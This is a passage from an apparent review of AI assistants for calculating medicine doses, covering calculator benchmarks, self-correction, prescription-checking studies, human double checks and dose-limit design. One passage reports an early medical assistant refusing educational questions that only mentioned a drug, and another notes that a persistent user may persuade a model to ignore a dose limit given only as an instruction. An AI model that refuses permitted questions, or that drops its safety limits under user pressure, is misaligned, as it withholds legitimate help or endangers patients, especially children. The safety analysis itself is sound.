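The eight test examples evidently didn't expose it. The system picks them at random, so a tool can pass without ever meeting a particular drug. If one example in ten involved hydrocortisone, for instance, the chance of drawing none in eight would be:

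0.9⁸ = 43%

A better set would include at least one example for every drug and route that the tool accepts.

### When nobody names the calculator

MedCalc-Bench questions name the calculator to use, but a doctor on a ward is more likely to ask how worried to be about a patient's chest pain. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 tasks like the doctor's question. The model had to work out which calculators to use, get the patient's data by querying a hospital-style database, and calculate the results. It could also search the web and run Python.

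The table gives results for some of the 23 models, plus a model the team trained itself, CalcMate-30B.

| Model | Right calculators chosen | Right data found | Results correct | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 71% | 34% | 3.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 54% | 28% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 53% | 27% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 55% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 19% | 1% | 3.41 |
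| CalcMate-30B | 66% | 75% | 20% | 8.21 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at calculation but got only a third of its results right. The same model family does far better when the question names the calculator and supplies the note, so most of the drop in accuracy seems to occur before the arithmetic starts. Weaker models often guessed the names of database tables instead of looking them up, then kept sending queries that failed.

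Zhu and colleagues connect greater use of Python with more accurate results, but their own figures suggest a looser relationship. Llama 3.1 70B ran Python more than three times per task and got almost nothing right, while GPT-5 hardly used it and came third. CalcMate, which the team had trained to use tools heavily, ran Python about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 and was less accurate. Running a calculation in code does little to help if the model has chosen the wrong score or the wrong blood test.

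Some of the marking is debatable. GPT-5 drafted the sequence of calculators for each task and people reviewed it, so a model that chose a different but sensible calculator would have lost credit. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed library of 77 calculators on 2,268 cases. In some cases the question named one calculator, while in others it described a clinical goal that required several, such as judging stroke and bleeding risk before prescribing an anticoagulant. A third group of 62 cases required nested calculations, in which one calculator uses another's result. A kidney-adjusted dose has this structure because the prescriber must calculate creatinine clearance first.

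The system rewrites the question, retrieves up to 32 candidate calculators and lets the model choose among them. Before it runs a calculator, it checks that every input is present, has the right type and unit, and agrees with the patient's record. The table shows how often each system's final result was correct when all of them used the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

| System | One named calculator | Several, unnamed | Nested |
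|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' library | 80.2% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| MedRaC | 75.4% | 13.7% | 0% |
| MeNTi | 58.4% | 15.6% | 61.3% |

*MeNTi* (2025) is an earlier system with its own fixed toolkit of 281 medical tools. MedRaC nearly kept pace when the question named the calculator but did much worse when it didn't. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to MedRaC's search. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that search had always placed the right formula among the top two, even in a collection of 785, but those questions contained the calculator's name. MedRaC scored zero on the nested cases with all six models, though, so its collection may have lacked the formulas.

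Without the input checks, accuracy on nested cases fell from 75.8% to 64.5%. Catching errors early is especially useful in these cases because an error in the inner calculation carries into the outer one.

When the question named the calculator, most of the remaining errors were wrong values or categories. When it didn't, the largest problems were choosing the wrong calculators and failing to retrieve the right ones. Accuracy fell from 69% for calculators with up to three inputs to 43% for those with more than seven. Part of the shortfall on unnamed calculators may come from the answer key. The team built most of those cases by merging existing questions about the same patient, so choosing a calculator that suited the patient but had no question in the old dataset would count as a mistake.

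### What carries over to dosing

Only a small part of this evidence concerns doses. It consists mainly of the 40 opioid and steroid conversions in Ming and colleagues' study and the corresponding cases in Zhong and colleagues' test, where steroid conversion was among the seven calculators with the most errors. None of these studies reports how well a tool calculates millilitres of syrup or a pump rate from a prescription.

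The results on steroids suggest that dosing tools will fail differently from risk scores. Zhong and colleagues found that models could usually extract the inputs for dosing questions, and that the errors tended to be in the program. For scores such as HEART, the program was usually right and the inputs were wrong. Developers of dosing tools should therefore put more effort into testing the code, at least where the question already contains the drug, dose and route.

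Dosing tools also need to handle missing facts more carefully than risk scores do. Zhong and colleagues tell the small model to leave a required field empty if the note doesn't support a value, but to record a yes-or-no condition as "no" if the note doesn't mention it. That is sensible for a risk score, since a doctor rarely lists every disease a patient lacks. In a paracetamol calculator, the same rules would stop the calculation if the child's weight were missing, but would assume the child had no liver disease if the parent didn't mention it. A dosing tool needs a third option, "unknown", that makes the assistant ask about the condition.

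### New ways to go wrong

A faulty tool makes the same mistake for every patient the fault affects. Suppose a hospital converts 500 hydrocortisone doses a year. A model that writes new code each time and errs in 5% of cases will get about 25 wrong, probably in different ways. The tool that reads hydrocortisone as cortisone will get all 500 wrong by one fifth. But correcting the tool once fixes every future dose, and the hospital can work out which patients the error affected.

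Such faults are more likely to go unnoticed in large libraries of calculators. *AgentMD* describes how models wrote more than 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. Many of the faulty ones lacked a working program, which is easy to notice.

Calculators copied from a trusted source can also contain errors. Zhao and colleagues took the logic of 46 calculators from MedCalc-Bench, and Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's programs. If any of those errors survived in both the library and the answer key, wrong results would have counted as correct.

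A model can also skip the tool. GPT-5 ran Python in about one of every 17 of Zhu and colleagues' tasks. Skipping it may do little harm when the task is to add five small numbers, but models are much less reliable at equations with exponents. In Zhong's and Ming's systems, the answer always comes from the program. A general chat assistant usually chooses whether to use a calculator, and its reply may look the same either way.

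The model can make a final error when it puts the result into words. A tool may return 8.75 mL and the model may still tell the parent to give 8.75 mg. Nobody seems to have published a rate for this kind of mistake in medical calculations. Ming and colleagues' design avoids one version of it, because the script prints the answer and no model rewrites it. But the model also writes the sentence that the script prints, including the unit, and Python will print "mg" after a volume without raising an error.

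Showing the code helps only if someone compares it with the patient. An illustration in Ming and colleagues' paper describes a 73-year-old white man with kidney disease. The script beside it calculates kidney function for a 49-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 10.6 mg/dL, which gives about 6.3 mL per minute. The result printed underneath is 49.677, exactly what the equation gives for the 73-year-old if his creatinine is 1.4. The researchers probably pasted in a script from another case. A doctor given the same mismatched output on a ward would have to check the numbers in the code against the patient's note to find the error, because the program would work and the result would look precise.

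## Checking the answer by machine

Running the mismatched script again would have exposed the problem, because its output wouldn't have matched the printed result. Software can run checks like this on every answer with little computation. A check's usefulness depends mainly on whether it can make the same mistake as the answer. A model that rereads its own working can repeat most of its mistakes, far more than a program that recalculates the dose from a fixed rule could.

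### Rereading the answer

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can correct their own answers by rereading them. Using a method called Self-Refine, eight models criticised their answers to the 940 cleaned MedCalc-Bench cases and revised them if they found a mistake, for up to five rounds. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.07% to 44.84% on rule-based calculators and from 43.93% to 44.93% on equation-based ones, a total of 12 more correct answers. No model gained more than 4 percentage points on either type, and several got worse. A worked example in the prompt helped GPT-4o far more, adding 19 points on rule-based calculators and 10 on equation-based ones.

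With rereading, Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101 and its unit errors from 204 to 46. But its formula errors rose from 757 to 818 and its missing values from 308 to 716, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in numerical errors to the repeated corrections. The revised answers may also have shown less working, giving the judge fewer sums to mark wrong and fewer inputs to find.

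The formula errors are easier to explain, because a model can't discover a formula it never learned by rereading its work. It can discover that way that 210 ÷ 24 isn't 87.5, since the working contains everything it needs. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* made a similar argument in 2023 and recommended outside feedback, such as the results of running code.

### Why a model repeats its own error

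Models often fail to correct errors in their own replies, even when they are able to. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. One model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

Tsui measured this "blind spot" as the share of correct answers that a model loses when the error is its own. If it reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error and in 28% after its own, the blind spot is:

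1 − (28 ÷ 80) = 65%

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025.

Training data probably explain much of this. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently already correct many of these errors.

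Real mistakes are harder to fix. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A checklist in the prompt can draw a model's attention to a step it skipped, but in DoseBench it also made models overcautious.

Newer models recheck their work without being told to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed what the model had already written. Most of the confirmed steps may have been right, so this doesn't prove that rechecking fails. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models became much better at finding errors in their own solutions and in other models' after training on that task.

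### Answering several times

Asking a model the same question three times and taking the majority answer works well against random slips. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The models in DoseBench often repeated the same mistake, which can happen when a model applies a wrong rule rather than making a random slip. An assistant therefore needs another check even when its repeated answers agree. Rewriting the quantities in the question mainly produced false alarms.

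### A second model

A different model may apply a rule that the first one lacks, but models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Some of the excess is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But accurate models agreed on more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it also tended to accept the errors they shared.

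Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote scored lower even though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Two models that apply the same wrong rule can even give the same wrong dose, as ChatGPT and Copilot probably did with local anaesthetic.

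*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of combining models on medical consultations. A model could revise its own advice, a second model could revise it, or a final model could merge several independent answers. The results improved only if a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, which suggests that models from different companies made fewer of the same errors.

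More than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. A reviewer that judges only what the answer contains would miss most of them. A safer way to check a dose is probably to give a second model the original question without the first answer, then have software compare the two numbers.

### Models as checkers of prescriptions

Studies of models that review prescriptions measure how well the models detect errors made by others. A checker can miss a real error or flag a correct prescription, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

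For *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 cases about child patients, half of them with one error in the dose, frequency or choice of drug. Four assistants reviewed every case in English and Arabic.

| Assistant | Missed, English | False alarms, English | Missed, Arabic | False alarms, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
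| GPT-5 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 or 3 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

(The published counts for Gemini in English don't add up, so its number of missed errors is uncertain.)

Overall accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 86.7%. Within single specialties it ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, but each specialty had only 15 cases, so one case changes the figure by almost 7 points. The lowest specialty score was GPT-5's on respiratory cases in Arabic, where it missed four of the six errors. The cases were also artificially simple, since each had complete information and at most one error.

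Models missed far more problems in *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), which tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems. Kimi K2, the best of the five, missed 80, and GPT-4o-mini missed 148. On the 94 problems with dosage or usage, the share missed ranged from 21% for DeepSeek to 55% for GPT-4o-mini. The study didn't score false alarms, so a model that flagged everything could have done well.

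Normand and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review the medicines of 277 patients, using real NHS primary care records from north-west England, and a clinician judged the results. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and raised false alarms for 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got every issue and the proposed action right for only 130 patients (46.9%), including the 59 it correctly didn't flag. Among the 206 with a problem, it was completely right for 71, about a third.

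Most of the model's failures came from misjudging the patient's situation, and only 14% were factual errors. One woman took 3.75 mg of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains that dose. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third.

The perfect detection rate is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before judging each patient, which makes agreement more likely. The team also ran the model ten times per patient. It flagged the same patients again 96.4% of the time, but cleared the same patients again only 62.9% of the time, so another run might have raised more false alarms.

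In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Qwen3-14B with a database of drug leaflets missed none of 62 faulty prescriptions and wrongly flagged 15 of 151 correct ones. Two junior pharmacists missed 28 of the 62 working alone and one with the model's help. Only 11 of the prescriptions had a dosing error, so the results are weak evidence about rare dosing mistakes.

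Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, found a smaller benefit in a harder test. Six pharmacists looked for 91 errors in 40 complex cases from 16 specialties, with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They caught 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the alarms they raised, 43% were false with the model and 48% without it. For dosing errors, accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model. The researchers note that the model, which dates from 2024, didn't draw on a curated or current dosing reference.

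The value of an alarm also depends on how common errors are. In the Qwen study, 29% of prescriptions were faulty, and about 80% of the model's alarms were genuine. If only 5% were faulty, about 35% of its alarms would be genuine. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

### Recalculating the dose

Software can also recalculate a dose with a fixed rule, using inputs that a model extracts. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, tested this approach on 300 ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest. GPT-5.4 mini extracted each child's weight and adrenaline (epinephrine) doses. Expert-checked code then compared the doses with the recommended 0.01 mg/kg, classifying twice that amount as a mild overdose and ten times as a severe one.

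When the model judged the records without the code, it missed 10% of the overdoses, and 28% of its alarms were false. With the code, it missed 21% and 15% of the alarms were false. Recalculation therefore made the alarms more trustworthy but let more overdoses through. (The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 97.9% for overdoses, but its results table gives 85%.)

Across the checks for overdoses and late doses, extraction failures caused missed errors in 22 records, and faulty logic caused them in six. Some of the extraction failures were empty values. If a program can't find a weight, it should report that it couldn't check the dose, because otherwise the result looks the same as if the dose had passed.

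The program should also take the weight from the original record. If it reuses the 31 kg that the assistant entered for the 14 kg child, it will calculate the same 465 mg and miss the overdose.

### Limits and units for one child

A dose-range check compares a dose with fixed minimum and maximum limits. It is simple and robust because it doesn't have to calculate the right dose, but it can catch only doses outside the limits. A unit test checks that the numbers and units in an answer are consistent.

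The table shows the results of three such tests on the five slips from the opening example. The correct dose was 210 mg, or 8.75 mL of syrup at 24 mg/mL. The first test stops any single dose above 1,000 mg. The second stops any dose above 20 mg/kg, using the weight that the assistant used. A limit of exactly 15 mg/kg would stop the 240 mg dose that the NHS gives a four-year-old, which is 17 mg/kg for this child. The third test multiplies the volume by the concentration and checks the result against the stated milligrams.

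| Slip | Over 1,000 mg? | Over 20 mg/kg? | Do volume and amount match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 lb passes for 31 kg: 465 mg, 19.4 mL | Passes | Passes at 15 mg/kg | Passes |
| Decimal point moves: 2,100 mg, 87.5 mL | Stopped | Stopped at 150 mg/kg | Passes |
| 210 mg becomes 210 mL | Passes | Passes at 15 mg/kg | Stopped: 210 mL holds 5,040 mg |
| Daily amount in each dose: 840 mg, 35 mL | Passes | Stopped at 60 mg/kg | Passes |
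| Bottle is really 250 mg per 5 mL | Passes | Passes at 15 mg/kg | Passes |

The 1,000 mg limit stops the tenfold overdose for this child but not for a small baby. If a 3 kg newborn should get 30 mg, a tenfold overdose is 300 mg, well under the limit. At 15 mg/kg, a tenfold error stays below 1,000 mg in any child lighter than about 6.7 kg, so software for children also needs per-kilogram limits.

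The unit test has to compare the numbers as well as the unit labels. A test that only checks for millilitres would accept "210 mL" even if the number were wrong, because millilitres are the right unit for a volume.

None of the three tests catches the wrong weight, because it makes both the dose and the maximum calculated from the per-kilogram limit 2.2 times too high. To catch this error, the software needs a fact that doesn't depend on the weight, and age works well. The NHS dose for a four-year-old is 240 mg, so 465 mg should trigger a warning, and 31 kg is an unlikely weight for a child of three or four. A similar age check might have caught the 25 kg recorded for the 17-month-old girl.

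If the assistant assumes the wrong bottle, its calculation also passes every test, because the arithmetic is correct for that bottle. The mistake can only be found by checking the label, so the assistant has to ask the parent to read out the strength or send a photo of the label.

### What should happen when an answer fails

Software can block the answer, ask a question or show a warning. The choice should depend on what the failed test reveals:

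- Block the answer if the dose can't be right for this patient, as with 150 mg/kg of paracetamol, or if the volume and the milligrams contradict each other.
- Ask if an input is missing or unlikely. For the 14 kg child, the question would be whether 31 is the weight in pounds or kilograms.
- Warn if the dose is acceptable but repeating it could exceed the daily limit, as with 9 mL for this child.

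Some designs change the dose instead. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a program that runs between a language model and an insulin pump. If the model proposes too much insulin, the program cuts the dose to the highest amount allowed. If glucose is fairly low and falling fast, it cancels the extra dose. A pump that runs by itself may need a rule like this because there may be nobody to answer a question.

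Cutting the dose to the 20 mg/kg maximum would hide the misplaced decimal point from a parent. The 2,100 mg would become 280 mg, which is still a third more than the intended dose.

*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a herbal prescribing system that blocks prescriptions that break its rules and makes the model write new ones. It also flags patients under 14 or over 70 for human review. Having the model rewrite the prescription avoids silently correcting it, but a model that keeps trying will eventually produce a dose within the limits, and that dose may still be wrong. It seems safer to allow one new attempt and then pass the question to a pharmacist, with the rejected answer attached.

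Checks also need a clear scope. *MDIA* (2026), a medical assistant built from several models, checks drugs against the patient's condition and either refuses or adds a warning. An early version also refused educational questions that only mentioned a drug. Its developers fixed this by limiting the check to output that someone might act on, such as a prescription or discharge sheet. A dosing assistant could run its checks whenever a reply contains an amount to take, and send the question to a pharmacist if the assistant has no dose limits for that drug.

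## Having a person check the dose

A pharmacist who takes over a question from an assistant can also get the dose wrong, and so can the nurse or parent who gives it. Nurses averaged 93% on the nine written questions that ChatGPT-4o and Claude both answered perfectly. Doses are harder to get right in practice, because people work them out between interruptions and measure them with whatever tools they have.

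### How often people get doses wrong

Parents often mismeasure liquid medicine even when they know the dose. In a randomised experiment reported in *Liquid medication errors and dosing tools* (Yin, Parker and Sanders, 2016), parents measured liquid doses with different tools and labels. About 84% made at least one error, and 21% measured more than double the right dose at least once. *Dosing errors persist in liquid medication for children* (Healio, 2016) reports that each parent in the experiment made nine attempts, that 25.3% of attempts were wrong, and that 68% of the errors were overdoses. The odds of an error were more than four times as high with a cup as with an oral syringe.

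If every attempt had the same 25.3% chance of going wrong, more parents would have made a mistake:

1 − 0.747⁹ = 93%

The actual figure was lower, so some parents probably made errors repeatedly while others rarely did.

In an earlier study, *Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors* (2014), Yin, Dreyer and colleagues observed 287 parents whose children had received prescriptions in two emergency departments. They counted an error when the measured amount was more than 20% off the dose the parent intended, which for an 8 mL dose means less than 6.4 mL or more than 9.6 mL. By this standard, 39.4% of parents made an error.

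Parents' measuring errors limit how much a more accurate assistant can help at home. If an assistant gives the wrong dose 5% of the time and parents mismeasure 25% of the time, the child gets the right amount in about 71% of cases. Cutting the assistant's error rate to 1% raises that to 74%, while cutting the parents' error rate to 15% instead raises it to 81%. But most measuring errors are much smaller than tenfold, so the assistant's mistakes could still cause more of the harm.

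Error rates in hospitals are high too, but they cover much more than arithmetic. *Prescribing errors in children* (Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled estimate that 17.5% of orders for children contain a prescribing error. In *Medication administration errors in children*, observers found errors in 37.0% of 5,137 doses. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, 68.0% of 1,093 doses in newborn intensive care involved at least one error, but the errors included giving a drug at the wrong time or alongside an incompatible one. Of the errors, 219 were wrong doses, so at most about one dose in five was the wrong amount.

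### Tenfold errors and how many reach the child

Tenfold errors are much rarer. Tse and Tuthill (2020), in *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, asked paediatricians and hospital pharmacists across Wales to report every case for two years. They received 50 reports, or one for every 3,797 admissions. Someone noticed 30 of the errors before the child received the drug. The other 20 reached the child, or about one for every 9,500 admissions. Five children suffered temporary harm.

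The safety newsletter Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) describes a review that found 252 tenfold errors in five years at one children's hospital. Staff caught most of them, but 22 caused harm. Almost 30% of the 252 errors would have given the child far too little, compared with 14% (seven of the 50) in Wales. A tenth of an antibiotic dose can be dangerous too, so a check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

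Both counts include only errors that staff noticed and reported. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019) filmed teams treating simulated emergencies for *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* reports that the clinicians later identified only two of the 52 errors, so the true number of tenfold errors is probably well above the reported number.

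Under-reporting also makes human checks look better than they are, because staff know about the errors they caught and may never learn of the rest. Reports suggest that checks stop roughly half of errors. *Key Points on Medication Errors*, from the EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center, cites a US database in which 49% of emergency department errors reached the patient and about 3% caused harm. *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, by Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues, found that staff at a Mexican hospital intercepted only 3.7% of prescription errors in children's chemotherapy.

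### One note that reassured everyone

HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children* describes how a tenfold error passed one check after another. (HSIB was the forerunner of HSSIB.) Felicity, a four-year-old who weighed 15.2 kg, needed dalteparin, a drug that prevents and treats blood clots, at 100 units/kg twice a day:

15.2 × 100 = 1,520 units

The doctor correctly rounded this to 1,500. The hospital's prescribing system offered a ready-filled syringe of 15,000 units. The doctor selected it, meaning to change the number, but forgot. In the comment box, the doctor wrote "as per discussion with haematology". The blood specialists had discussed the drug, but at the lower dose.

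A pharmacist thought the dose looked high and consulted the children's formulary, but then saw the "15" and misread 15,000 as 1,500. Over the weekend, several nurses questioned the dose, and one called it "whacking". Each time, the comment and the pharmacy's approval reassured them. In two of these checks, a nurse looked up the dose in the formulary and found that it was out of range. One of those nurses knew that very ill patients sometimes get unusual doses.

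Felicity received the overdose five times. A nurse preparing dalteparin for another child noticed that Felicity's box held an adult strength that the ward didn't normally stock. After Felicity vomited blood, the nurse calculated the dose from the formulary and found the error. A scan showed a new bleed in Felicity's brain, and HSIB concluded that the overdose had contributed to it.

HSIB distinguishes checking that a syringe matches the prescription from verifying that the prescription is right. Felicity's syringes matched the prescription every time. A nurse who compares a syringe with an assistant's answer is doing the same limited check and will miss any mistake in the answer.

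### Two checks and one mistake

In an independent double check, a second person works out the dose without seeing the first person's answer. In a primed check, the first person tells the second what answer to expect, for example by saying, "This is 1,500 units, isn't it?"

Patient Safety Solutions notes that, in other industries, people who oversee someone else's work get it wrong up to 10% of the time. Suppose two people who each miss 10% of errors check 100 wrong doses.

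| How the checks are related | Missed by the first person | Also missed by the second | Share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| The second person misses half of what the first missed | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| The second person accepts whatever the first accepted | 10 | 10 | 10% |

In the middle row, the second person can still miss 10% of the errors overall: five of the ten that the first person missed, and five of the 90 that the first person caught. Testing each checker separately would therefore not show that the pair lets through five times as many errors as an independent pair. The same applies when the two checkers are a doctor and an AI assistant.

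Nearly all double checks on hospital wards seem to be primed. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Of those, 3,296 got a primed check and 36 got an independent one.

Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than with a single one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase in the odds. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

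Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention to a check they had chosen to do. Nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful in general, so the check itself may not account for all of the difference.

Other evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the other measured only how often staff did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The US safety organisation ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, agreeing that good studies are lacking but arguing that hospitals should still use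 independent checks judiciously. This is reasonable because the disappointing results come mostly from checks that weren't independent.

Hospitals have to be selective about double checks because they take so much time. In Westbrook's study, each one took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. If both sets of figures applied to the same ward, preventing one error would take about 1,160 double checks and 124 hours. The real numbers are probably lower, because such low error rates suggest that the older study missed many errors.

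A second person can also miss errors or skip parts of the check. In the filmed emergencies, the double check could have stopped 29 errors, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list, and fewer than half checked the dose.

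*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists reasons nurses skip the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the risk is low. Shared responsibility is another problem, because the person preparing the dose may rely on the checker to catch a mistake while the checker assumes the first person was careful. An assistant could make this worse if a nurse counts it as one of the two people.

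### What scanners, prescribing systems and pumps can catch

Machines don't get tired, but each one checks a dose against only certain information. A bar-code scanner checks the drug in the nurse's hand against the order and the patient's wristband. Felicity's 15,000-unit syringe would have passed the scan because the order was for 15,000 units.

Scanning is better suited to mix-ups between drugs. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, examined 440 potassium incidents in Finnish intensive care units. In 105 of them, the problem was the wrong drug, usually because someone had picked up potassium chloride by mistake. A scanner could catch many of those. Another 149 involved the wrong concentration, and in 93 of these the solution was too strong for the small vein it was going into. A scanner would miss that unless the system also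 had a record of which kind of line the patient had.

Electronic prescribing removes bad handwriting, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports two Australian studies in which electronic medication systems modestly reduced errors in giving drugs. But their dose limits may be weak or missing. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a 2019 test of seven prescribing systems in 22 NHS hospital trusts, in which 90.7% of deliberately incorrect orders for children went undetected. The same system gave different warnings in different hospitals, because each hospital sets up its own. A developer who connects an assistant to a prescribing system therefore can't assume that the system will stop a bad dose.

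Smart pumps compare the programmed rate with stored limits, so they can catch a decimal point misplaced at any earlier stage. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reviewed 21 error reports from newborn intensive care and found six decimal errors, three in ordering and three in programming the pump. Five led to a rate ten times too high and one to a rate ten times too low. A pump with suitable upper and lower limits could catch all six.

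Taking the calculation away from staff may help most with the largest errors. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* compared a calculating app with the usual methods in simulated resuscitations of children. Nurses prepared 20 infusions each way. They got 14 doses wrong with the usual methods, one by a factor of more than 50, and none wrong with the app. That difference is far too large to be chance, but 20 doses are too few to prove that the app is safe, because an error rate of about 14% would still produce 20 correct doses in a row about one time in 20.

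Patient Safety Solutions describes another simulation, in which trainee doctors used either a book of precalculated doses or a card that listed doses in milligrams per kilogram. The book didn't reduce prescribing errors overall, but it made tenfold errors much less likely. A reliable calculator in an assistant should have a similar effect.

### Why people override alerts

In the children's hospital with 252 tenfold errors, staff had often overridden a warning on a pump. This is understandable if most warnings are false. Suppose a hospital writes 1,000 orders a week, two of them dangerously wrong, and its software raises 100 alerts, including one for each dangerous order. A nurse who dismisses every alert will be right 98 times out of 100, and each dismissal makes the next one feel safer.

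Staff can also answer a warning before anyone raises it. Felicity's doctor told HSIB that he often filled in the comment box because nurses tended to query doses, and he might not be on the ward to explain. The comments saved everyone time when the doses were right, but in Felicity's case the comment had the same effect as overriding an alert.

One solution is to show fewer alerts and make the most serious ones impossible to dismiss. Felicity's dose was 987 units/kg, and the formulary dose was 100 units/kg. A limit of 300 units/kg would have stopped it and still let doctors prescribe somewhat unusual doses. That limit would miss a twofold error, so the software also needs a second limit, closer to the usual dose, above which it only asks the doctor to confirm. An absolute limit will occasionally block a dose that a specialist intends. A pharmacist should then be able to approve the dose after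 recalculating it from the patient's record, but the specialist should not be able to override the limit by typing a reason into a box.

A dose limit is especially easy to get around in a chat. A parent who hears that a dose is too high for a 14 kg child can reply that the child weighs 31 kg, or start a new conversation and leave out the earlier doses. If the only limit is an instruction to the model, a persistent user may also persuade the model to ignore it. The limit should be in separate software that checks every reply, and if the child's weight suddenly changes, the assistant should ask about it instead of giving a new dose.

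### Showing a dose so that mistakes stand out

Medication-safety bodies have standards for writing doses, most of which an assistant can follow without any drawback. Therapeutic Research Center's *Keeping Pediatric Patients Safe* calls for metric units, a limited range of concentrations and the dose per kilogram beside every total. Its rules about zeros are the same as those in ISMP Canada's list. The Emergency Nurses Association, quoted in State of Oregon's *Pediatric Weights Case Based Presentation* (2021), wants staff to measure and record weights only in kilograms. The table applies these rules, and some from Patient Safety Solutions, to an assistant's reply.

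| Rule | Mistake it prevents | What the assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms only | Dosing a 31 lb child as 31 kg | "Weight used: 14 kg" |
| Millilitres only | Using a tablespoon for a teaspoon | "8 mL" |
| Dose per kilogram beside the total | Missing a tenfold error in a small child | "192 mg (about 14 mg/kg)" |
| Strength beside every volume | Giving the right volume from a stronger bottle | "8 mL of the 120 mg in 5 mL liquid" |
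| No zero after the decimal point | Reading 5.0 mg as 50 mg | "5 mg" |
| A zero before the decimal point | Reading .5 mg as 5 mg | "0.5 mg" |
| No needless decimals | Reading 72.2 mg as 722 mg | "72 mg" |
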